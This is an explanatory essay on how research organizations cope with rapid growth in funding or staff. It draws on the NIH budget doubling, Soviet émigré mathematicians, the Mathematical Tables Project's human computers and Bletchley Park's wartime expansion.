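L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. It is positive if earlier ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if the easy discoveries run out. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers produce ten times as much new knowledge a year. If it is 0.75, they produce 5.6 times as much, and if it is 0.5, they produce 3.2 times as much.

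The true value is uncertain, and economists often assume one and test how much their conclusions depend on it. The number of researchers and the stock of knowledge have both grown for decades, so it is hard to tell whether researchers are duplicating more work or discoveries are getting harder. Jones himself had doubts about the usual form of the equation, saying in 2005 that "at this point we have little reason to believe that it is correct" (quoted in Borjas and Doran 2012, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*).

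A single exponent may also be too simple for a surge. A thousand researchers who arrive in one year with similar training are more likely to crowd into the same problems than a thousand who arrive over thirty years, who can spread into new subjects as these open up. This would make λ lower for fast growth than for slow growth.

### When money arrives faster than people

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending pays salaries. Because training a scientist takes years, much of any sudden increase in spending goes into higher pay for existing scientists.

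Goolsbee tested this with wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households. Government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, got no such raise, which makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50% too high. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for companies that get no government money, so they do less of it.

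Suppose a government raises research spending by 50% and scientists' pay rises by 20% as a result. The larger budget then pays for only 25% more scientists, because 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. If λ is 0.75, the additional scientists raise the yearly output of new knowledge by about 18%.

The effect on pay should weaken over time as better salaries attract more people, if universities train them. Paul Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2000) argues that American policymakers subsidized companies' demand for scientists without considering whether universities would respond by training more, and that the way higher education was organized limited their response.

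### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, had such an increase between 1998 and 2003. A coalition in Congress had proposed doubling the NIH budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examined what followed.

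Annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 76% increase after adjusting for consumer price inflation. In the decade from 1987 to 1997, it had grown by only 40%. The budget then rose by only 3% in 2004 and not at all in 2007, when it was worth 6.6% less than in 2004.

Laboratories had expanded in the meantime, and their heads needed grants to keep them open. The table shows Freeman and Van Reenen's figures on new applications for the NIH's standard research grant.

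| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% |

The NIH made slightly more awards in 2006 than in 1997, but it received about 50% more applications. Some of the increase came from researchers applying more often because their odds had worsened. The average number of submissions per award rose from 1.7 in 2003 to 2.1 in 2007. The scientists who review these applications had less time to do so because they were writing more of their own. The surge in funding therefore led to a surge in reviewing work, which continued after funding had stopped growing.

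Much of the harm fell on younger scientists. Postdocs, who work in a senior scientist's laboratory after finishing a doctorate, do much of the hands-on research in biology. Their number grew by 18% during the doubling, while the number of senior faculty grew by 13%. Neither group grew afterwards, so postdocs hired during the doubling were competing for senior jobs when no more were being added. Postdocs' prospects had been worsening since long before the doubling. About three quarters found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought no more than 20 to 30% could expect academic research positions in the 2000s.

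It is hard to tell how much research the money bought. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published. But most of those grants predate the doubling, and scientists who missed one may have found money elsewhere. Publication counts also don't measure quality, and nobody knows what would have happened with a slower increase. Most biomedical scientists believed the doubling had significantly sped up discovery.

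Freeman and Van Reenen argue for gradual growth by assuming that disruption rises faster than the size of the change. If opening x new laboratories in a year causes x² units of disruption, opening five in one year causes 25 units, while opening one a year for five years causes 5. They recommend setting a long-term level of research and moving toward it smoothly. They also suggest that universities put part of each grant into a fund to support researchers when budgets level off.

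### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Borjas and Doran studied a surge in researchers rather than funding. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States, which already had about 29,000 active mathematicians. The newcomers published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, while the Americans averaged 7.

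Soviet restrictions on travel, letters and publishing had separated Soviet and American mathematicians for decades, and the two groups had specialized in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Almost nobody had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so Americans had not chosen their subjects with Soviet competition in mind. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet research to those whose work did not, before and after 1992.

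American mathematicians whose work overlapped more with Soviet research became less productive. Complete overlap was associated with 0.13 fewer papers a year than no overlap, or 2.2 fewer over 17 years. Borjas and Doran describe this difference as a fall of around a third, but most losses would have been smaller, because even among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation with Soviet research was 0.63. In the quarter of mathematicians with the most overlap, the number of papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations fell by about a fifth. Mathematicians early in their careers were especially likely to stop publishing.

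Americans who wrote papers with the émigrés produced the same number of highly cited papers as before. They may already have been stronger mathematicians, since people don't choose coauthors at random. Overall, the émigrés' papers roughly replaced the ones Americans no longer published, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much.

Their explanation is that jobs, journal pages and readers' attention were limited. Unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991. Federal funding for university research in mathematics fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s. When the chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, all refused. Comparisons between countries also fit this explanation, because the size of the effect depended on both how many émigrés a country received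 and how closely its mathematicians were tied to the international journals.

Limited journal space also makes paper counts a poor measure of what the newcomers added. If journals print a fixed number of papers, the count stays the same even when the mathematics improves.

Citations suggest that Americans did absorb Soviet knowledge. The share of their citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even the share going to papers written before the collapse rose 40% above its earlier trend. Many of these papers had long been available in English, because American organizations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but American researchers did not always read the translations. In 1962, for example, NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth, although Soviet rockets had found it in 1959 and two translated journals had already reported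 it. Once Soviet mathematicians arrived, their American colleagues could ask them about Soviet work directly. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, told him about relevant Soviet work.

In a later study of the same episode, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis found that coauthor teams grew more in the subjects where Soviet mathematicians had been strong. They attribute this to the amount of new knowledge, which gives people who can't master all of it more reason to work with someone who knows another part.

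### German Jewish chemists and the difference between the cases

An earlier migration had a different result. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scholars from German universities in 1933, and some of the chemists among them moved to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that patents by American inventors rose by 31% in these chemists' research fields relative to the fields of other German chemists.

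The émigrés might have been working in fields that were about to grow anyway, or American employers might have favored chemists from such fields. The study therefore also used the pre-1933 fields of all the dismissed chemists, whether or not they reached the United States, because American demand did not determine whom the Nazis dismissed. This method also indicated a substantial increase. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, not from established inventors who became more productive.

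Chemistry had room for newcomers because companies could hire them to work on new products and patent offices do not limit how many patents they grant. In mathematics, the Soviet émigrés and young Americans competed for many of the same university jobs. The émigrés' students produced more over their careers than other students at the same universities. But students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style subjects did worse, and their losses outweighed this gain.

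The two studies also covered different groups. Borjas and Doran mostly followed people who were already mathematicians, while the 31% figure covers every American inventor in a field, including those who entered it later. Neither study found that established researchers became more productive. Waldinger's research on the scientists left behind in Germany is consistent with this. As Borjas and Doran summarize it, doctoral students suffered when eminent supervisors left, but the supervisors' remaining colleagues did not become less productive.

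Some of the new inventors in the émigrés' fields may have moved there from other fields of chemistry. If so, those fields produced fewer patents as a result, and the 31% figure overstates the gain to American invention as a whole.

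## Dividing calculation among people without mathematical training

An organization can shorten training by giving newcomers narrower jobs. The offices that produced mathematical tables made jobs so narrow that many of their workers only needed to know how to add. Scientists, navigators and surveyors looked up logarithms, sines and other values in these printed tables. Workers with the job title "computer" calculated the entries.

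### The Nautical Almanac and de Prony's workshop

In 1766 the British government authorized Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, to publish navigational tables every year as the *Nautical Almanac*. According to History of Information's *Computing the "Nautical Almanac"*, his human computers worked by hand in separate places. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) notes that "comparers" oversaw them. When two computers calculate the same page, distance makes it harder for one to copy from the other. The almanac had still become notorious for errors by the early nineteenth century.

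In 1793 the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for the most accurate logarithmic and trigonometric tables ever made. The metric reform divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, so surveyors needed new tables. De Prony later wrote that he took his plan for dividing the work from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker does one step.

Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, reconstructs the workshop from its manuscripts and payrolls. A few mathematicians chose the formulas. A second group, who knew calculus, used the formulas to calculate starting values and prepared the sheets. The third and largest group filled in the sheets by adding and subtracting.

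A worker can compute a table of cubes using only addition. The first five cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The differences between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are always 6. To find the next cube, the worker adds 24 + 6 = 30, then 61 + 30 = 91, then 125 + 91 = 216. With logarithms, no row of differences is exactly constant, so small errors build up. The second group therefore supplied a new starting value, usually every 200 entries, and the worker's last line had to come close to it.

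De Prony claimed in 1801 that he had employed 60 to 80 computers, and in 1832 that he had employed 150 to 200. Roegel thinks there were never more than 20 or 25. The workshop calculated about 400,000 entries twice, in roughly 500 working days. If each computer finished 100 correct entries a day, 16 people could have done the work. The well-known story that they were hairdressers who had lost their jobs in the Revolution may be true of two or three of them.

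The staff finished in 1796, but nobody printed the full tables. Money ran short, and the cadastre, the land survey office that employed them, closed in 1799. Starting in 1819, Britain considered sharing the cost of publication, but it wanted angles in ordinary degrees, which would have required redoing the calculations.

### The Mathematical Tables Project

The largest of these offices, the Mathematical Tables Project, began as unemployment relief. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), which created jobs for Americans during the Depression, started it in New York in 1938. *Prehistory*, a short history by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the project's peak staff at about 450, and NIST elsewhere dates that peak to 1940. The Christian Science Monitor reports more than 300 for that year.

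The leaders of the Mathematical Tables Project had to find work for the labor they already had. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, observes that the aim was less to finish quickly than to keep people busy with something useful. Most of them worked with pencil and paper, although desk calculators were common by then. The project is therefore good evidence that untrained people can produce accurate tables, though not that this was a cheap way to produce them.

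Arnold Lowan, who taught mathematics and physics in New York, directed the project. He recruited Gertrude Blanch from his evening class on relativity after noticing how good her assignments were. She already had a doctorate in mathematics but was keeping the books for a hat store. Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) describes the project's supervisors as people with advanced degrees whom other employers would not hire as mathematicians, including women, Jews, Black people and disabled people. Because of the Depression and discrimination, the project could recruit experts as well as laborers.

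In *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, written for the Mathematical Association of America, the historian David Alan Grier describes Blanch's job. Useful methods were scattered across astronomy, physics, electrical engineering and other fields, so she sent assistants to search three New York libraries. She then turned the methods into worksheets that people with little mathematics could follow.

Most of the human computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black and negative numbers in red. A sign on the wall gave the rules that black plus black made black and red plus red made red. If a sum included both colors, they handed the sheet to Group 2.

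### One table from start to finish

The project's table of natural logarithms, published in 1941, shows how this worked. Its first two volumes give the logarithm of every whole number up to 99,999, to 16 decimal places. The planners started from a table that Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, had spent six years calculating in the eighteenth century. His table gave the logarithms of the first 2,200 whole numbers, and of primes and some other numbers up to 10,009.

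Many of the missing entries needed only addition, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms: ln AB = ln A + ln B. Primes above 10,009 have no smaller factors to add. For these, the planners used the two neighboring numbers:

ln n = [ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] / 2 + 1 / (2n² − 1)

The full formula has further terms, but for numbers this large they are too small to matter.

The number 10,037 is prime, but 10,036 is 52 × 193 and 10,038 is 42 × 239, and Wolfram's table has all four factors. A worksheet for it could look like this, with 10 decimals instead of the 20 that the project carried:

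| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 3.9512437186 and 5.2626901889 | 9.2139339075 |
| 2 | Add 3.7376696183 and 5.4764635519 | 9.2141331702 |
| 3 | Add the results of steps 1 and 2 | 18.4280670777 |
| 4 | Halve the result of step 3 | 9.2140335389 |
| 5 | Add 0.0000000050 | 9.2140335439 |

Different people can do different steps without knowing what a logarithm is. A planner or one of the few people who did division can supply the small correction in step 5. Rounding made the last digit 9 instead of the correct 8. Carrying 20 decimals and printing only 16 kept such errors out of the published table.

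The staff then checked the 20-decimal values by taking differences, rounded them to 16 decimals and took differences again. They also compared most of the table with a British table of common logarithms by A. J. Thompson, adding the entries in groups of ten and converting only the totals. The comparison covered about 80,000 numbers and, by Roegel's account, turned up no error in either table. The introduction to the volumes lists 13 faulty values in Wolfram's table, most or all of which were probably misprints.

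Two more volumes cover decimals from 0 to 10. The staff produced them by subtracting ln 10,000 from the entries they already had, and checked that the totals for each group of ten differed by the right amount. This test could catch a subtraction error, but not a wrong logarithm in the original volumes, because the error would carry over into the new ones. The comparison with Thompson's table was a stronger check because his errors were unlikely to be the same as theirs.

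Printing could introduce new mistakes, so in 1795 de Prony's office planned to use eight proofreaders in two teams. Each team would compare two copies of every proof page with the two manuscripts, and the printer would supply new proofs if the corrections on the copies differed. It is not known how much of this plan the office carried out.

### Checking by differences

Differences can reveal a mistake without anyone repeating the calculation. For the cubes of consecutive whole numbers, the third differences are always 6, so the fourth differences are always zero. If a human computer writes 135 instead of 125 for the cube of 5, some of the fourth differences will not be zero.

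| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Cubes as written | 1, 8, 27, 64, 135, 216, 343, 512, 729 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 71, 81, 127, 169, 217 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 34, 10, 46, 42, 48 |
| Third differences | 6, 16, −24, 36, −4, 6 |
| Fourth differences | 10, −40, 60, −40, 10 |

A single error of size e produces the pattern e, −4e, 6e, −4e, e in the fourth differences. The middle term, 6e, lines up with the wrong entry. Here it is 60, so the entry is 10 too high. The checker needs only subtraction to produce the rows and can look for jumps without knowing how the table was calculated.

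Logarithms follow no such exact rule, but their higher differences are small and change smoothly. Near 10,000, the fourth differences in a 16-decimal table are about −6 units in the last place, and rounding can shift them by up to 8 units. So an error of 100 units would stand out, but one of a single unit could go unnoticed.

The method also misses errors that affect neighboring entries in a similar way. If every cube in the table is 5 too high, the differences are all still correct. Leaving a small term out of a formula could have much the same effect, since neighboring entries would be off by nearly the same amount.

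### When two computers make the same mistake

Offices also had two people calculate the same entries and compared their answers. Suppose each person independently gets 1% of entries wrong, and their answers match once in 100 times when both are wrong. The chance that an entry contains an uncaught error is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A table of 100,000 entries would probably contain no uncaught errors.

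Now suppose that half of each person's errors are shared, with both writing the same wrong number. These correlated errors affect 0.5% of the entries, and the comparison catches none of them, so the same table would contain about 500 uncaught errors. It would also look more accurate to a supervisor, because the two computers would disagree on only about 1,000 entries instead of 2,000. A third computer who makes the same mistakes would not catch them.

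Grier writes in his MAA article that Blanch soon learned for herself that people who use the same technique on the same calculation tend to make the same mistakes. Even calculating every number three times was not enough, so she relied on differences. Two people may also start from the same misprint or read an unclear instruction the same way.

De Prony's staff produced two manuscript copies of the tables, probably by separate calculation in the part covering 1 to 10,000. For the 105 numbers from 9,896 to 10,000, Roegel found 102 wrong values in each copy. The copies differ in only 21 places, so at least 81 entries have the same wrong value in both. These errors are in the last few of 19 decimals, so they may not have mattered if de Prony wanted only 12 to be exact. Roegel suspects that the staff wrongly dropped a term from a formula.

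The second group, who knew more mathematics than the rest, almost certainly calculated this part. Roegel suggests that their work may not have gone through the same checks as the work of the people who only added.

Elsewhere the two copies are nearly identical, including their mistakes. The two computers may not have made the same mistakes originally, because when their results disagreed, the staff seem to have redone one calculation until the copies matched. This could have left both copies with the same wrong value.

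The writer Dionysius Lardner claimed in an 1834 article that de Prony had sometimes received the same wrong number from three or more people working separately. Lardner was arguing for Charles Babbage's calculating machines, and *Automatic Computation* notes that Babbage supplied most of the article's technical material, so both men had a reason to emphasize human error.

### Work that nobody had reduced to steps

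The project could use hundreds of untrained people only after somebody had turned a problem into arithmetic. An untrained person who could add could carry out the five steps for 10,037, but could not have discovered the formula behind them or judged which terms were safe to leave out. Grier counts 12 mathematicians alongside the 450 computers. If those 12 could prepare only enough worksheets for 450 people, hiring another 450 would not have increased the project's output.

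Tables suited this arrangement because one plan served for thousands of entries. For a table of 100,000 entries, 100 hours of planning comes to less than four seconds per entry. If the same planning went into a problem with a single answer, the planner might have nearly solved it by the end. Even so, the mathematician John von Neumann used the project to test a new method, linear programming, which was developed around the time of the war to find the best choice within fixed limits.

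Even simple arithmetic can leave room for judgment. De Prony's instructions did not fully specify when to round a number or which row of differences to treat as constant, and the manuscripts are inconsistent on both points. Some computers may have improved on the method themselves. Roegel thinks de Prony realized too late how much he had left unspecified.

### Distrust, war work and closure

Many scientists distrusted the New York project because it was a relief program. Before Lowan took the job, the WPA had struggled to find a mathematician willing to lead it. One member of the National Academy of Sciences argued that the poor cannot be scientists, because mathematicians are successful people and the poor are not. He wanted to spend the money instead on fellowships, which Grier says might have supported about 30 students. Outside mathematicians often ignored Blanch's letters and requests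 for reviews, and some visitors set up similar offices without crediting her.

The accuracy of the tables was the best answer to these critics. The NSA's history *The Mathematical Tables Project* reports that users found few errors, if any. But accuracy alone did not earn the project much respect. According to NIST, its standing improved when Cornelius Lanczos, a physicist who had worked with Einstein, joined the planning committee, which suggests that scientists judged the work partly by who was doing it.

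During the war, the staff calculated tables for ballistics, radio navigation and clearing minefields with bombs, and did some work for the Manhattan Project. Blanch removed physical descriptions and units from secret problems so that the computers could not guess what they were working on. They could still do the arithmetic, but they could not notice a physically absurd answer. Blanch repeatedly failed to get a security clearance because she knew too many people whom investigators considered suspect.

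The WPA gave up the project in early 1943. Its sponsor, the National Bureau of Standards, took over with support from the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. The bureau's *Mathematical Tables* (1947) lists the project's office under a new name, the Computation Laboratory. Part of the staff moved to Washington in 1948, by Roegel's account, and electronic computers gradually took over the calculations.

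Two veterans of the project, Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun, edited the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* (1964), which Grier says is probably the best-selling mathematics book in history. Many of its contributors had learned their skills at the project, both on the computing floor and in lunchtime seminars.

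## Recruiting and organizing thousands of codebreaking staff at Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, a country house northwest of London, was the wartime headquarters of the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), Britain's codebreaking agency. Its staff worked on many enemy systems. The best known is Enigma, a German machine whose rotating wheels replaced each letter of a message with another. Like the table-making offices, GC&CS turned mathematical problems into narrow jobs that newcomers could learn quickly. But it had to work in secret, and its opponents kept changing the systems it was trying to break.

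The totals below are from *Historicising Knowledge-Intensive Organizations*, for which Grey and Sturdy (2006) used personnel returns. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (Smith, 2021) gives the numbers of Wrens (members of the Women's Royal Naval Service) and WAAFs (members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force).

| Date | Total staff | Wrens | WAAFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | about 200 | – | – |
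| March 1942 | 1,576 | 159 | 162 |
| December 1942 | – | 613 | 400 |
| December 1943 | – | 1,874 | – |
| December 1944 | 8,743 | 2,546 | 1,553 |

The total staff at Bletchley Park may have reached 2,500 before March 1942, when the diplomatic section had just moved to London. Staff numbers doubled during 1942, according to that year's annual report. They peaked at about 8,955 in January 1945 and fell to 5,781 by the end of the war. Historians who count 10,000 or more probably include people whom the staff returns leave out.

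If the figure of 2,500 is right, the staff grew by about 9% a month until early 1942 and about 5% a month from then until the end of 1944. The early growth was therefore harder on experienced staff, because each had more newcomers to train, even though far more people arrived later.

About three quarters of the staff were women, and the armed services supplied 5,599 of the 8,955 people in January 1945. Perhaps 1,000 people did codebreaking, translation, research or intelligence assessment. Most of the others ran machines, typed, filed or looked after their colleagues. By July 1944 the administrators were housing about 8,000 people and serving more than 30,000 meals a week.

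### Recruitment and training

The first recruits came through personal networks. Before the war, GC&CS used its university contacts to earmark about 60 men. Some took a course in peacetime, and all had joined by the time war broke out. Harry Hinsley, a Cambridge history student, got an interview in July 1939 because his tutor suggested him, according to Spartacus Educational's *Francis Harry Hinsley*.

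A tutor knew whether a student was able and could keep a secret, and the student had some reason to trust an invitation to a job that nobody would describe. But recruiting through tutors missed people without the right connections. Derek Taunt, who joined the Enigma work in 1941, thought he might have arrived earlier if he had gone to a different school or Cambridge college.

Later recruits came through the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Labour and the armed services. A postwar review by Nigel de Grey, a senior manager at GC&CS, found the Foreign Office's recruits exceptionally good. The Ministry of Labour's lower-grade workers often had poor morale and did poor work. According to Grey and Sturdy, GC&CS generally had enough codebreakers but found it harder to recruit maintenance mechanics, skilled radio operators and clerical supervisors. Conscription also took trained men. The authorities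 even called up Gordon Welchman, who ran one of the main Enigma sections, before agreeing to exempt men whom GC&CS declared essential.

Wrens operated most of the codebreaking machines. An official report on the work against a German teleprinter cipher, published by Codes and Ciphers, describes how managers assigned them to jobs. While the section was small, a new Wren could try several jobs. Later, managers gave each newcomer a fixed job based on the vacancies and a test at the end of her initial training. Several Wrens showed ability in codebreaking, but very few women at Bletchley became codebreakers, so the agency probably left some talent unused while it searched the universities for more.

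Training depended on the job. Bombe operators learned to run one machine after basic naval training, while translators needed to know a language. In 1942, GC&CS started a six-month course in Bedford that taught students, many of them classicists, only the written Japanese they needed for the work. The main section for army and air force Enigma did not prepare a training syllabus until 1943, so its earlier recruits probably learned mostly from colleagues.

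### One message through the system

Suppose a German air force unit in France radios a report to its headquarters in 1943. An operator at a British listening station writes down the letters as they arrive in Morse code, and the message then goes to Bletchley by teleprinter or motorcycle courier. The network of listening stations, called the Y Service, employed about 10,000 people. Beaumanor, one of the largest, had 1,300 operators for 196 radio sets. The number of skilled operators and sets limited how much of the traffic the stations could catch.

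Intercepted Enigma traffic from the German army and air force went first to Hut 6, where clerks registered it and sorted it by key. A key was the set of wheel and plug settings that every unit on a network used, usually for one day. Once the codebreakers found a key, they could read all the messages sent with it, just as one plan served for thousands of entries in a mathematical table. A message filed under the wrong key would stay unreadable. *The History of Hut 6*, the section's official history, puts the volume in mid-1944 at about 140,000 message parts a month.

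Next, a codebreaker guessed a phrase, called a crib, from the original German. If a station sent a weather report every morning, its message probably contained the word *Wetter*. Enigma never replaced a letter with itself, so the codebreaker could rule out any position where a letter of the crib lined up with the same letter in the intercepted text. Each letter of the crib has a 1 in 26 chance of ruling out a random position, so a 20-letter crib rules out about 54% of positions. Good guesses depended on records of earlier messages and on a few people who knew the habits of particular German stations.

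The codebreaker then drew up a "menu," a diagram of how the crib's letters would have to correspond to the intercepted ones. Wrens used it to set up a bombe, an electromechanical machine that searched for the key. Three wheels with 26 positions each can be set in 26³ = 17,576 ways. The German air force could choose and order three wheels from a set of five in 60 ways, so there were about a million possibilities before counting the plugs. The bombe ran through the positions and stopped at any that did not contradict the crib. Someone then tested each stop, because some were accidental.

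Each bombe needed ten operators to cover 24 hours, so 200 machines needed about 2,000. The machines' output also depended on how quickly staff moved from one job to the next. In August 1943, about 65 standard bombes completed 7,975 jobs. In December 1944, about 130 completed 20,887, roughly a third more per machine. *The History of Hut 6* credits much of the improvement to better communication between sections and to daily timing records, which showed staff where the delays were.

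After Hut 6 had the key, trained typists entered the message into British cipher machines modified to work like Enigma, and the German text came out. A shortage of these typists could leave messages unread even after the codebreakers had succeeded.

The text then went to Hut 3, where more than 550 people translated messages, assessed them and sent reports to the relevant military commands, which decided how to use them. Translators needed to understand military abbreviations and equipment as well as German. Clerks copied names, units and places onto index cards, because a message seldom meant much alone. A request for spare parts might be useless until the index showed that the officer who sent it had been in another country a week earlier. By the end of the war, Bletchley's indexes held several million pieces of information.

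### What secrecy cost

Most people in this chain knew only their own part. Managers told staff not to discuss their work with other sections, and many learned only decades later that Bletchley had broken Enigma. The rule limited what any one person could give away. But people who do not know the purpose of their work are less likely to notice a mistake or an opportunity, a drawback Gertrude Blanch also accepted when she removed the units from secret calculations.

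Radio operators at the Sandridge listening station complained in their union journal, probably in late 1943, that nobody told them enough about whom they were listening to. One proposed that the staff see a few decoded messages and choose three or four people to visit Bletchley. In January 1944 Sandridge was catching 35% of its assigned traffic, compared with 49% to 64% at four other stations. Boredom may have contributed to the lower rate, but the figures do not prove that it did, because some radio links were much harder to hear than others.

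siginthistorian (2022), in *Need to Know and Action-On*, gives a clearer example. Because secrecy rules gave decoded messages special protection, staff came to think they were more valuable than other intelligence. The section studying German experimental weapons could not get the listening stations to cover the radio networks that carried news of the V-1 and V-2, because that news came from unenciphered messages and operators' chat. siginthistorian also suspects that the rules helped delay the replacement of Allied codes in the North Atlantic after decoded messages had shown that the Germans were reading them, though there has been little research on this.

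By the end of the war, one section controlled all British listening resources in Europe and told everyone involved what it needed and why. It could, for example, check a reserve unit's radio network once a week and use the receivers for something else on the other days. siginthistorian thinks that strict secrecy was probably right in 1940, when many newcomers had no experience of secret work, but that it made intelligence production less efficient for most of the war.

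### The letter to Churchill

In October 1941, a few missing clerks and typists were delaying the work of Britain's best codebreakers. Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry had spent months asking for staff through the normal channels. On October 21 they wrote directly to Winston Churchill, who had visited Bletchley the month before. The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* reproduces much of the letter, which made three requests:

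| Staff needed | Effect of the shortage |
|---|---|
| About 20 untrained women clerks for the punch-card section | No night shifts, so naval keys came at least 12 hours late each day |
| About 20 trained typists | Some Middle East messages had gone undecoded since May |
| Wrens to test the bombes' results | Codebreaking staff had to do the testing |

The first two requests came to about 40 people, or less than 2% of the staff if the total was near 2,500. The letter suggested that these people had been so hard to get because the sections were too small to convince officials easily that their requests mattered. An official allocating labour for the whole country could easily overlook a request for 20 clerks, and might not know that a day's naval intelligence depended on them.

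Churchill ordered General Ismay, his chief military assistant, to give the codebreakers everything they wanted "on extreme priority" and to report back. On November 18, Ismay reported that Bletchley was getting its staff very quickly, though not all had arrived.

The letter praised Edward Travis, the deputy head, for supplying plenty of bombes. But there were only about six by late summer 1941, and the sections competed fiercely for time on them. In February 1942, Alastair Denniston, who had run the agency since 1919, moved to London with the diplomatic section, and Travis took charge at Bletchley with a more elaborate structure of directors. Smith reports that the historian Keith Jeffery linked the change directly to the letter. Smith also cites the fights over the bombes as a cause. The agency had grown very fast under Denniston, but not fast enough to keep up with the machines and the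 number of messages.

### When more staff would not have helped

In the same month, German U-boats in the Atlantic switched to an Enigma machine with a fourth wheel. Hut 8, the section for naval Enigma, could read almost none of their messages for more than ten months.

The extra wheel had 26 positions, so the existing bombes could take up to 26 times as long to test a crib. A six-hour job could take six and a half days, and by then the key would have changed. To keep up, Hut 8 would have needed 26 bombes and 260 operators to do the work previously done by one bombe and ten operators. Hiring more clerks and typists would not have helped, and more operators would have been useful only with more bombes.

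Hut 8 could read U-boat messages again because British sailors took codebooks from a sinking U-boat in October 1942. The books supplied reliable cribs for short weather reports, which the old bombes could test because the U-boats sent these reports with the fourth wheel in a neutral position. More engineers might have produced a fast four-wheel bombe sooner, but engineers were scarce too. By early 1944, the armed forces had taken so many Post Office technicians that GC&CS had trouble finding suitable men to maintain its existing machines.

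An earlier delay had more to do with doubts that German codes could be broken. At the start of the war, Frank Birch, who became head of the naval section, was told that all German codes were unbreakable and not worth putting experts on. Sale's *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* quotes a wartime assessment that Turing was the only codebreaker who at first thought naval Enigma worth attempting. The bombe's supporters also had to fight for funding because nobody could be sure it would work. Hiring more clerks in 1939 would have made little difference while the people in charge doubted there was anything for them to do.

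Even a well-staffed operation could break fewer keys while doing more work when the Germans improved their security. The bombes made about 107,000 runs in June 1944 and roughly 200,000 a month in early 1945, but *The History of Hut 6* records 945 broken keys in one month in mid-1944 and only 478 in one month in early 1945. The Germans had introduced new devices that made Enigma harder to break, although the confusion of their final defeat may also have affected the count.

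### A factory or a productive muddle?

Historians disagree about how to describe the organization this growth produced. Jon Agar describes a university-like agency that became an industrial one, with finely divided labour, many staff, and machines at the bottlenecks. R. A. Ratcliff also describes a production line, and credits Bletchley's success partly to bringing codebreaking together in one place.

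The typing room fits this description well. The work was so dull, and the conscripted typists so uninterested, that managers introduced what de Grey called "factory methods". They recorded the output of each shift, machine and typist, then moved people where they were needed.

Christopher Grey's book *Decoding Organization* (2012) describes a less orderly Bletchley. Smith (2014), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*, summarizes Grey's view that different ways of working became "twisted together", with machine operators closely supervised and codebreakers and translators given considerable freedom. Lamont (2012), in *From Bletchley Park to NICE*, a review of Grey's book, mentions 47 fairly autonomous sections. The army, navy, air force and Foreign Office all had staff at Bletchley with overlapping responsibilities, an arrangement that Nigel de Grey blamed in his own review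 for constant quarrels. Within a section, though, a major might work for a lieutenant or a younger civilian who was better at the job.

Informality could lead to discoveries that no manager had asked for. Analysts at Bletchley had found no pattern in the call signs of German aircraft. On a quiet night at the Cheadle listening station, two staff members sorted the aircraft's messages by the style of their call signs. The groups they found later helped them show that a German air unit had nine aircraft, not the 12 that the Air Ministry had assumed. The London Review of Books' *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi* describes this as an example of Bletchley's "creative anarchy". Unlike the operators at Sandridge, these two evidently knew enough about the purpose of the messages to experiment with them.

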